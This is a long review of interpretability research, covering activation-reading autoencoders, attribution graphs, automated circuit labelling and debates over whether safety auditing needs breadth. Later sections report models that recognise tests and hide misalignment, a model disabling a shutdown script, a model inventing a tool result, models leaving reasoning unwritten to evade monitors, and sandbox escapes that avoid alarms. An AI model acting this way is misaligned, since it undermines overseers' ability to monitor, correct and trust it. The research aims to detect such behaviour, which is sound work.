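*nla explanations can be shortened without harming*, a LessWrong post, describes training NLAs for Qwen3-8B with a small penalty for every token. Descriptions became 28% shorter with almost no change in FVE, and about 40% shorter with a drop of 0.015. With the largest penalty, the descriptions contained little except the last few words of the input. Those words are very useful for rebuilding an activation but don't help someone looking for hidden reasoning. A model's suspicion that it is being tested might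 take up only a small part of the activation, and leaving it out would then lower FVE very little.

The FVE is also a poor guide to which NLA is more informative. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions included information known to be available. Bazzani and Mossing found that, within a single training run, scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, descriptions became less likely to identify when a text was written, or a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem, even as the reconstructions continued to improve.

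Other experiments do support the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente's group paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. These changes would have ruined the reconstruction if the verbalizer's wording contained a private code, but the FVE fell only slightly, so the information is mostly in the text's meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what a description mentions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor produce activations from both versions. They then scaled the difference between the two activations and added it to the model's own. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the rhyme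 with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the original activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme. The description had identified something with a causal role, but the reconstruction was not good enough to replace the activation.

### How much of a model and a text an NLA covers

Anthropic's main NLAs each read one activation at a time, from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The open version for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 53 of 80. If we count one activation per layer and position, an NLA applied at every position would read one in 80 of that model's activations, or 1.25%. This figure understates its reach, because the residual stream at layer 53 still carries much of what earlier layers wrote. But the NLA can't read what later layers add, or earlier information that the model used and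 removed before layer 53.

Even this much reading takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so it would write about 5 million tokens to describe the whole 10,000-token text. Fraser-Taliente's group considers it impractical to read every position in transcripts much longer than this text, and agents working on real tasks often produce longer ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also rules out large-scale monitoring during training.

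In practice, researchers read descriptions for only a sample of tokens. To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente's group took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each transcript. In one scenario, where responses were several thousand tokens long, suspicion showed up less often in these descriptions than in the model's written reasoning. The model's written remarks about a possible test took up only a small part of each response, and suspicion was absent from the descriptions even at tokens right beside those remarks.

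Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The activation oracle for Llama-3.3-70B, a model more than twice as large, took 90 hours on the somewhat newer H200 chip. The descriptions also depend on the choice of layer. In an audit of a model with a hidden motive, an NLA at a layer just before the midpoint produced descriptions that named the motive, but an NLA at a layer two thirds of the way through did not.

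*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. A developer could therefore train an NLA early and reuse it on several later versions, as long as the model changes only slightly.

### Reading more layers and longer passages

Bazzani and Mossing tried to extend this reach using Qwen3-8B. They first checked whether a standard NLA reveals anything that asking the model would not. They asked Qwen to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen received either the text itself or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. Across 32 phrasings of the question, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions, so the activations evidently contained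 information that Qwen could not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could replace the NLA for these facts.

To cover more layers, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the activations from all layers between 8 and 35 at the chosen position. The reconstructor still rebuilt only the layer 24 activation, because rebuilding others as well brought no clear benefit. Results with the standard NLA had suggested that the extra input might help. On six of 20 models trained to keep a word secret, it revealed the word more often when given an activation from an early layer, even though it had been trained only on layer 24. The multi-layer version revealed more of the secret words and did at least about as well on the other tests.

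A small added attention layer covers earlier positions by combining the layer-24 activations from all preceding tokens into one extra input. It gives more weight to positions whose activations match the current one in a learned way. This improved descriptions of when a text was written, because clues to the period are scattered through the text, but made little difference elsewhere. A brief final training phase that rewarded true statements also made the combined version more accurate.

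These changes give the verbalizer more information about one position, but someone reading a long transcript still needs a description for every position. To reduce that number, the researchers rescale the activations in a window of consecutive tokens to the same length, average them and have the verbalizer describe the result. With windows of 256 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 40 descriptions.

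Whether information survives averaging depends on how many tokens carry it. If the activations in a 64-token window also contain unrelated content that varies independently from token to token, averaging them shrinks that content to about 1/√64, or one eighth, of its usual strength. Information present at every position keeps its full strength and so stands out eight times as clearly as before, while information present at only one position shrinks to 1/64 of its strength and stands out one eighth as clearly.

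The experiments followed this pattern. In the models with a secret word, the word was readable mainly at the start of the assistant's reply, and the NLA recovered it less often each time the window grew. In another test, Qwen could not complete its tasks because a tool was broken, and it invented a result without disclosing this. Signs of the invention were spread over the whole false passage. Descriptions revealed it more often as the window grew, until the window was longer than the passage, and less often after that. Training the NLA on averaged activations helped it recover secret words from wide windows, but performance still depended on the width.

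Averaging activations over a window of tokens makes long transcripts practical to read when the aim is to find content that the model represents throughout a paragraph. It is least reliable for a decision that the model represents at a single token, and a researcher who does not know what to look for cannot choose the right window in advance.

None of these changes made much difference on two of the tests, which were to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer and to identify the age of a blog's author. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little more information about either than a standard NLA already finds. Whether the hint caused the error depends on what the model would have done without it, which a description of the model's actual state may not reveal. For the same reason, giving an NLA wider inputs does not make it explain the computation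 in more depth. Fraser-Taliente's group acknowledges that its descriptions show what an activation encodes at one point, not how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model carries out.

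## How far can circuit analysis itself be automated?

To trace a circuit like the one for indirect objects, people search for the components that matter, label what each one does, group those with the same role and test the result. Programs can now do the search, and in 2026 researchers began using language models for much of the labelling and grouping. People still do most of the work of choosing what to study and proving that an explanation is right.

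Researchers first automated the search for circuits. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the indirect-object paper, and several colleagues published ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly removes connections the task does not need. It returns a circuit but does not describe what the parts do. Its units are also very coarse, often whole attention heads, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Because running a separate experiment for each connection takes a lot of compute, later methods estimate the effects of many components at once from gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a component changed slightly.

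### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first compute that the state is Texas, or it might use a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph for the prompt to investigate which of these happens. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

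The researchers begin by building a replacement model, in which more readable units stand in for the MLP neurons. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder does not rebuild its input but reads the residual stream before an MLP layer and predicts what the MLP will add to it. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer's MLP output and every later one:

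*ŷ*ₗ = *W*₁→ₗ *a*₁ + *W*₂→ₗ *a*₂ + … + *W*ₗ→ₗ *a*ₗ

Here *a*₁ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer 1, *W*₁→ₗ converts them into a contribution to layer *l*, and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

A model that runs on these features alone often behaves differently from the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder matched the original's top prediction on only 50% of prompts. The researchers therefore add an error term at each layer and position to correct the difference for the prompt under study. They also fix the attention patterns, the weights that each head gives to earlier positions, at their original values. The output then matches exactly, but the error terms have no interpretation, and the replacement may still compute the output differently from the original.

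The next step is to calculate how much each feature *s* contributed to each later feature *t*:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would add 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. The feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions, and it must pass a threshold for the feature to fire. The graph's nodes are the features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.

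Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes those with little influence on the output. By default, it removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain.

A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups those with the same role into supernodes. In the Dallas graph these included "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" (features that make the model more likely to name a capital) and "say Austin". The right grouping depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features responds to the state's law and government, which is irrelevant to this prompt but could matter in another. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their output directions or their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

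The finished graph showed both routes to the answer. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Other connections ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Since the graph describes the replacement model, it still has to be tested on Haiku itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They also suppressed the "Texas" features while activating "California" features, found by asking the same question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so Haiku does use Texas as an intermediate step, even if that is not its only route to the answer.

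### How often the graphs give insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is a share of prompts that the researchers chose and judged themselves, so it doesn't measure how much of Haiku's computation they explained.

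A failure can also be hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote rhyming poems, the group found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the cases. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Researchers from five organisations later reproduced many of the findings on open models. In their joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that error terms were often so common that researchers could not trace the path they wanted.

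Reading a graph takes a trained person one to two hours, and validation can take longer. Generating one is much quicker, especially since Anthropic released free software for it in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Users of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the tools, soon generated more than 7,000 graphs. At one to two hours each, reading them all would take one researcher several years.

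### Circuits made of neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors leave parts of the graph unexplained. Arora and colleagues avoided both problems by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, though most researchers had expected such circuits to be far too large. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of computing gradients closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

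The group tested this on subject-verb agreement, for example whether Llama-3.1-8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These scores cover only the MLPs, because the attention heads ran as usual.

Much of the work on the Dallas question was still manual. The method automatically selected 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the researchers then picked by hand the 23 with the most meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups. The groups matched those Anthropic had found in Haiku, although the models and units of analysis were different. Scaling the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. This account left out the other 234 neurons, or 91% of the circuit, and the researchers acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still had too many neurons for a person to interpret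 easily.

### How ADAG groups and describes neurons

In April 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced *ADAG*, a system that automates the grouping and labelling they had previously done by hand. It traces circuits for a set of related prompts, then computes two profiles for each neuron in them. If *m* is the neuron's activation, *x*ᵢ is the embedding of input token *i*, and *y*ⱼ is the logit of possible next token *j*, the profiles consist of:

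input attribution of token *i* = *x*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ

output contribution to token *j* = *m* · ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*m*

The first profile records which words in the prompt made the neuron fire, and the second records which answers the neuron made more or less likely. Ordinary neuron labels focus on the text around the token where the neuron fires. Arora's group found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so these labels can omit what made the neuron fire.

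ADAG clusters neurons whose profiles are similar. Let *a* be the similarity of two neurons' input profiles and *c* the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, so that *a* is 0.9, but push the answer in opposite directions, so that *c* is 0. The ordinary average is 0.45, which might put them in the same cluster, but the harmonic mean is 0. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs that ADAG put in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering algorithm.

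Finally, language models describe each cluster's inputs and outputs, and ADAG scores the descriptions with the explainer-simulator method. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. ADAG's descriptions scored about the same as the expert's for inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and higher for outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison is somewhat biased towards ADAG, because ADAG generated 20 candidates for each description and kept the one with the highest score. It also tests only the descriptions, since people had formed the groups.

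When ADAG did the whole analysis itself, it found clusters that matched the known steps. Llama normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off most of the other clusters one at a time had little effect.

### A test on harmful medical advice

The researchers also tried ADAG on a behaviour that nobody had explained by hand. Transluce had found a prompt that sometimes leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give dangerous advice. In it, a user in a hurry complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, says they have five pills left over from breakfast, and can't remember which to take next. The model may recommend taking all five at once. Transluce had also written 150 variations of the prompt, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending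 on the wording.

ADAG grouped the neurons from these prompts into 20 clusters. The researchers then set each cluster's activations to zero or doubled them, and each time had another model judge 50 answers to the original prompt. The table gives the share of harmful answers for three of the clusters. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| ADAG's label for the cluster | Neurons | Set to zero | Doubled |
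|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |

The first cluster fires on "pills" and seems to protect against harmful advice, while the second fires on "ridiculous" and seems to encourage it. The 150 variations support this, since harmful answers were less common when the first cluster contributed more (a correlation of −0.70) and more common when the second did (0.71). ADAG found small groups of neurons with large effects on a safety failure and linked them to particular words in the prompt.

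The third cluster shows why the labels need checking. It is labelled as deflecting users towards safety, so switching it off should make harmful answers more common, but doing so eliminated them. Either the label is wrong or the cluster also does something else that the harmful answer depends on. Switching off the first cluster also had a side effect, raising the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. ADAG's account does not explain how a complaint about ridiculous advice leads the model to recommend an overdose.

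### Simpler ways to annotate a graph

Two other projects automate the grouping with simpler methods. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) has a language model write four or five variations of the original prompt, then uses fixed rules to classify each feature by where it fires in them. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" stands for Texas, while one that peaks on whatever word comes just before "capital" belongs to "say capital". Because each decision comes from an explicit threshold, a researcher can check and correct it.

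On the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, the rules put 458 features into eight groups, while the human annotation put 21 features into five. Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to the same question about a city in each of the other 49 states. They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked, and the graph's most influential features worked for at most six states.

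The method's success varied by topic. Using the same rules, Birardi and Paulo redirected 78% of answers about which author created a fictional character, 42% about company founders and 19% about painters' first names. These rates take the best result for each pair over several combinations of groups and strengths. Random features reached at most 8% under the same conditions.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) takes the most direct approach. It uses GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, to describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The model then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or discards groups in a final pass.

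They compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a model had to choose which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It was right 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. The automatic groups may have scored higher partly because the pipeline forms them from feature descriptions, which this test also uses. When the model had to pick out the texts that activate a group's features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

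Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups had a causal role. These cases are favourable because the intermediate step is easy to predict. On arithmetic, where the steps are harder to guess, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

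### A thousand graphs by hand and by machine

Patel and colleagues' pipeline costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585 nodes. The table compares this with the cost of the one to two hours a researcher would need, assuming an illustrative rate of $100 an hour.

| | Researcher | Pipeline, 80 nodes | Pipeline, 585 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graph | $100–200 | $0.03–0.06 | $0.61 |
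| 1,000 graphs | $100,000–200,000 | $30–60 | $610 |

Tracing 1,000 graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly six months to a year of full-time work. The pipeline's results are not equivalent to a person's, because a person also uses the connections between features and the features' positions in the model and the prompt, which the pipeline does not use. But the pipeline saves enough time to allow a different kind of research, in which nobody has to choose a promising prompt beforehand.

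Patel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. After the pipeline annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 rated them for signs of interesting computation, such as hidden intermediate steps or several competing answers. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs for human review and found two interesting.

In one, Gemma-2-2B predicted "Fork" as the next word of "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the passage had not mentioned water. When the model continued, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already planning to name a river. The other passage was about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best", and the graph had separate groups for several award categories, such as animation and documentary.

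The trial shows that screening can reduce the reading from 1,000 graphs to ten, or from at least 1,000 hours to perhaps 20. Two out of 1,000 is not an estimate of how rare interesting mechanisms are, because the researchers reviewed only those ten graphs and do not know how many of the other 990 they would also have found interesting.

### Models with circuits small enough to read

Another option is to train models whose circuits are simple from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. An algorithm then searched for the smallest set of components that could do a given task. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16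 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. This explains the computation down to individual weights, in far more detail than a graph of labelled groups.

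Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, Gao's group predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which the group had not analyzed.

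The group still interpreted these circuits by hand, spending about a day on each of three it had chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the group had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. It thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In a preliminary experiment, it trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations, so that changes to the sparse model could be carried over to the ordinary one.

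Researchers could also combine sparsity with automation. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large even in sparse models, so people may need automated help to understand them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. An automated system could then describe a sparse model's connections as well as its components.

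### What people still have to do

People still choose the behaviour and decide how to divide it up. ADAG's developers set by hand the related prompts and the number of clusters it needs. Patel and colleagues searched Wikipedia without a particular behaviour in mind, but they wrote the criteria for what counts as interesting.

Researchers also still work mostly by hand when they generalize from single prompts to an algorithm. Lindsey and Ameisen's group compares an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers compare many graphs and work out what they have in common. ADAG automates part of this by clustering neurons according to their roles across a set of prompts, but it does not turn the clusters into a description of the algorithm.

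Standard attribution graphs also leave out why attention heads attend to particular tokens, because they treat the attention patterns as fixed. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". A standard graph would show the name movers copying "Mary" but not why they attended to that name. Anthropic has extended the method to trace such effects, but Gao and colleagues note that the results are seldom simple, because the computation is spread over many heads.

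Testing an explanation is easy to automate when the expected result is known. Birardi and Paulo were able to run 44,596 interventions because they had a list to check each answer against. The highway example has no such list. The river features might reflect a plan to name a river, or they might be active only because highways often follow rivers. A researcher could test this by suppressing those features and checking whether the model still writes "Fork of the Flathead River". Neither ADAG nor Patel and colleagues' pipeline generates competing explanations like these or designs experiments to distinguish them.

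## Does safety need breadth that only automated description can give?

Anyone who traces a circuit, by hand or with a pipeline, starts from a behaviour or a prompt. Someone who has to decide whether a model is safe may not know which behaviour to start from. This is the main reason to want breadth, and the case for getting it from automated, language-based methods has four premises:

1. A dangerous behaviour may depend on a part of the model that nobody has examined.
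2. The share of a model that people can examine by hand grows with the hours they put in, and models grow faster.
3. The share that automated methods can describe grows with computing power and data, which are easier to add.
4. People can question the results and combine them only if the results are in language.

A targeted search would be enough if the first premise is false, and numerical tools that produce no text could provide the breadth if the fourth is false. Researchers disagree about these premises partly because they want different things from interpretability. In December 2025, three of them published competing plans for the field.

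### Full understanding, useful results or a trained assistant

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's papers on the GPT-4 dictionary and on weight-sparse transformers, wants to understand neural networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Programmers who switch to a proper debugger often discover that many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a mechanistic account to help most when several explanations fit the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming (hiding its real goals from its developers). Future models will also differ from current ones, and people who know why a safety technique works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

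Gao has no precise definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They can use causal scrubbing, or replace a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and plan to tighten them. Gao's main evidence of progress is the sparse circuits. The indirect-object circuit has 26 whole attention heads with 64 channels each, while the sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The sparse circuits have an advantage in this comparison because they come from models trained to be readable. Even in those models, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than the ones in the chosen circuits. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable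 model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped for something similar. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team says it no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable version of it in current models and tries the simplest methods first. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that measuring their reconstruction error had taught it little about whether they were useful, while testing them on practical tasks had taught it more. The team had expected classifiers built from sparse features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. The features did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for.

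Nanda's team takes its leading example of the pragmatic approach from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Nanda's team still describes ambitious work as one bet among several, and wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

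Jacob Steinhardt thinks both sides are partly right. In his view, the pragmatic researchers rightly test their work against real behaviour but pay too little attention to how a network's parts combine. The ambitious researchers take that structure seriously, but their route to useful results is indirect and possibly closed. He calls his alternative scalable end-to-end interpretability, and it has three steps:

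1. Choose a task that an agent can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internal structure. The agent might predict the result of an intervention, or find neurons whose ablation turns a given behaviour on or off.
2. Train an AI assistant on this task with a large amount of data. The assistant will probably become better than any person at understanding that one model.
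3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, either by forcing the information through a bottleneck that they can read or by rewarding explanations.

His first example is Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, which answer questions from a short list of concepts. He suggests that something more structured could replace the list, such as logical formulas that show how concepts combine. He also proposes rewarding an assistant for making claims that people can test, or for how well a person performs a task with its help. Another language model would stand in for the person during training. If the person replaced the decoder entirely, training would shape the concepts directly to help people answer questions.

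Steinhardt shares Gao's aim of complete understanding but wants the assistant to achieve it. Like Nanda, he prefers questions with checkable answers. His plan also follows the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, that methods which can use more computing power tend to overtake methods designed by hand. He presumes that a large enough assistant, trained on enough data, would reach complete understanding. Short of that limit, however, training on an average score does little to teach the assistant about rare behaviour, however harmful. Developers could add dangerous cases to the training data, but they would have to know which cases to add.

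### When models write down less of their reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is often easier to read than its activations. Nanda's team read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there because this simple method had worked.

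Developers typically have one AI agent check another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This method depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, and they are doing so less reliably. In May 2026, researchers at AISI described in *Loss of Oversight* how AI systems could become harder to audit and monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

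A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

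Monitors that check only a model's actions also missed more than before. In the weakest simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for previously tested models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

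Reasoning that a model does not write down still has to take place in its activations, so these results make tools that read activations more valuable, though the existing tools are not yet good enough. Interpretability does not yet offer insight comparable to written reasoning, and until it does, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that force models to write out long chains of reasoning.

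### Does an audit have to look everywhere?

One reply to the first premise, from a discussion of Lee Sharkey's research agenda Sparsify, is that an auditor worried about deception does not need to know how a model writes sonnets. The discussion began with the objection that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably cannot be much shorter than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model might therefore need a 10-terabyte manual, or about 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten the manual to 100,000 books, and a system might write passages only when a question required them.

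The other side accepted the estimate, suggested that AI systems could do most of the explaining and questioned whether every use needs a full explanation. Auditing for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, enough to recognise when the circuits for it are active. A method that has to keep working while developers train the model against it might require explaining more than 99.99%. Both percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. If the first is roughly right, the relevant part of the unshortened manual would fill about ten books, which a person could read.

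Before reading those ten books, however, the person would have to know which part of the network to describe. The reply therefore removes the need to understand everything in detail, but someone still has to search widely enough to find the right part. It also matters whether the search is meant to find a danger or rule one out. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that it is very hard to prove that a model contains no circuits for deception, because researchers can never be sure they haven't missed one.

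Some researchers have hoped to rule out deception by listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous, a plan called enumerative safety. Nanda discussed it with sceptics of mechanistic interpretability in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). The sceptics considered how much of GPT-4's performance an explanation recovers, on a scale that starts from a model whose components have been replaced by their averages. GPT-2 small is already most of the way up this scale. By a rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would account for performance no better than GPT-3.5's. An explanation that recovered 90% could therefore miss everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessors.

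Nanda found the point compelling but doubted that every use of interpretability needs 99%. He thought the important differences between the two models probably lay in a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, which researchers might study directly. He agreed that enumerative safety would need a very high percentage, perhaps 99.9%. A search for dangerous mechanisms can succeed with much less, because finding one is important even if half the model remains unexamined.

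Neither kind of search works if no single part is dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, one speaker raises the possibility that deception is spread so widely through a network that nobody could identify a deceptive part. Suppose a model has one mechanism for pleasing users, another for tracking what its supervisors can check and a third for finishing tasks. Each would get an accurate, innocent description. If the three together led the model to hide a failed task, an auditor could not learn this from even a complete list of parts and would need to know how they interact.

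### The complex-systems critique

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the bottom-up approach. It argues that AI models are complex systems, like the weather and the mind, and that understanding them should begin with higher-level patterns. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

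The critique's main argument is that a model's behaviour can't be compressed into a short explanation. A modern model takes up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could presumably have been far smaller. Any short account must therefore leave out the many special cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those cases.

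The essay also finds that earlier methods have a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the classifier's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance.

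The compression argument is convincing against the promise of a short account of a whole model. It is weaker against a system that answers one question at a time, because each answer only has to explain a particular decision. The point about special cases is harder to answer, and it applies to automated descriptions as much as to circuits. In the tests on artificial functions, for example, the agents usually found the general rule and missed the exceptions.

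The critique recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, published later in 2025, supports this advice because a single direction in the model's activations was enough to expose a problem with the tests. Activation-reading models also fit the critique better than neuron labels do, because they describe a whole activation at once. So the critique applies only to breadth achieved by labelling a model one component at a time.

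### What grows with researchers and what grows with compute

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives rough numbers for the second premise. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, at most about 3% had been found. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He described interpretability as in a race with the models' intelligence. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

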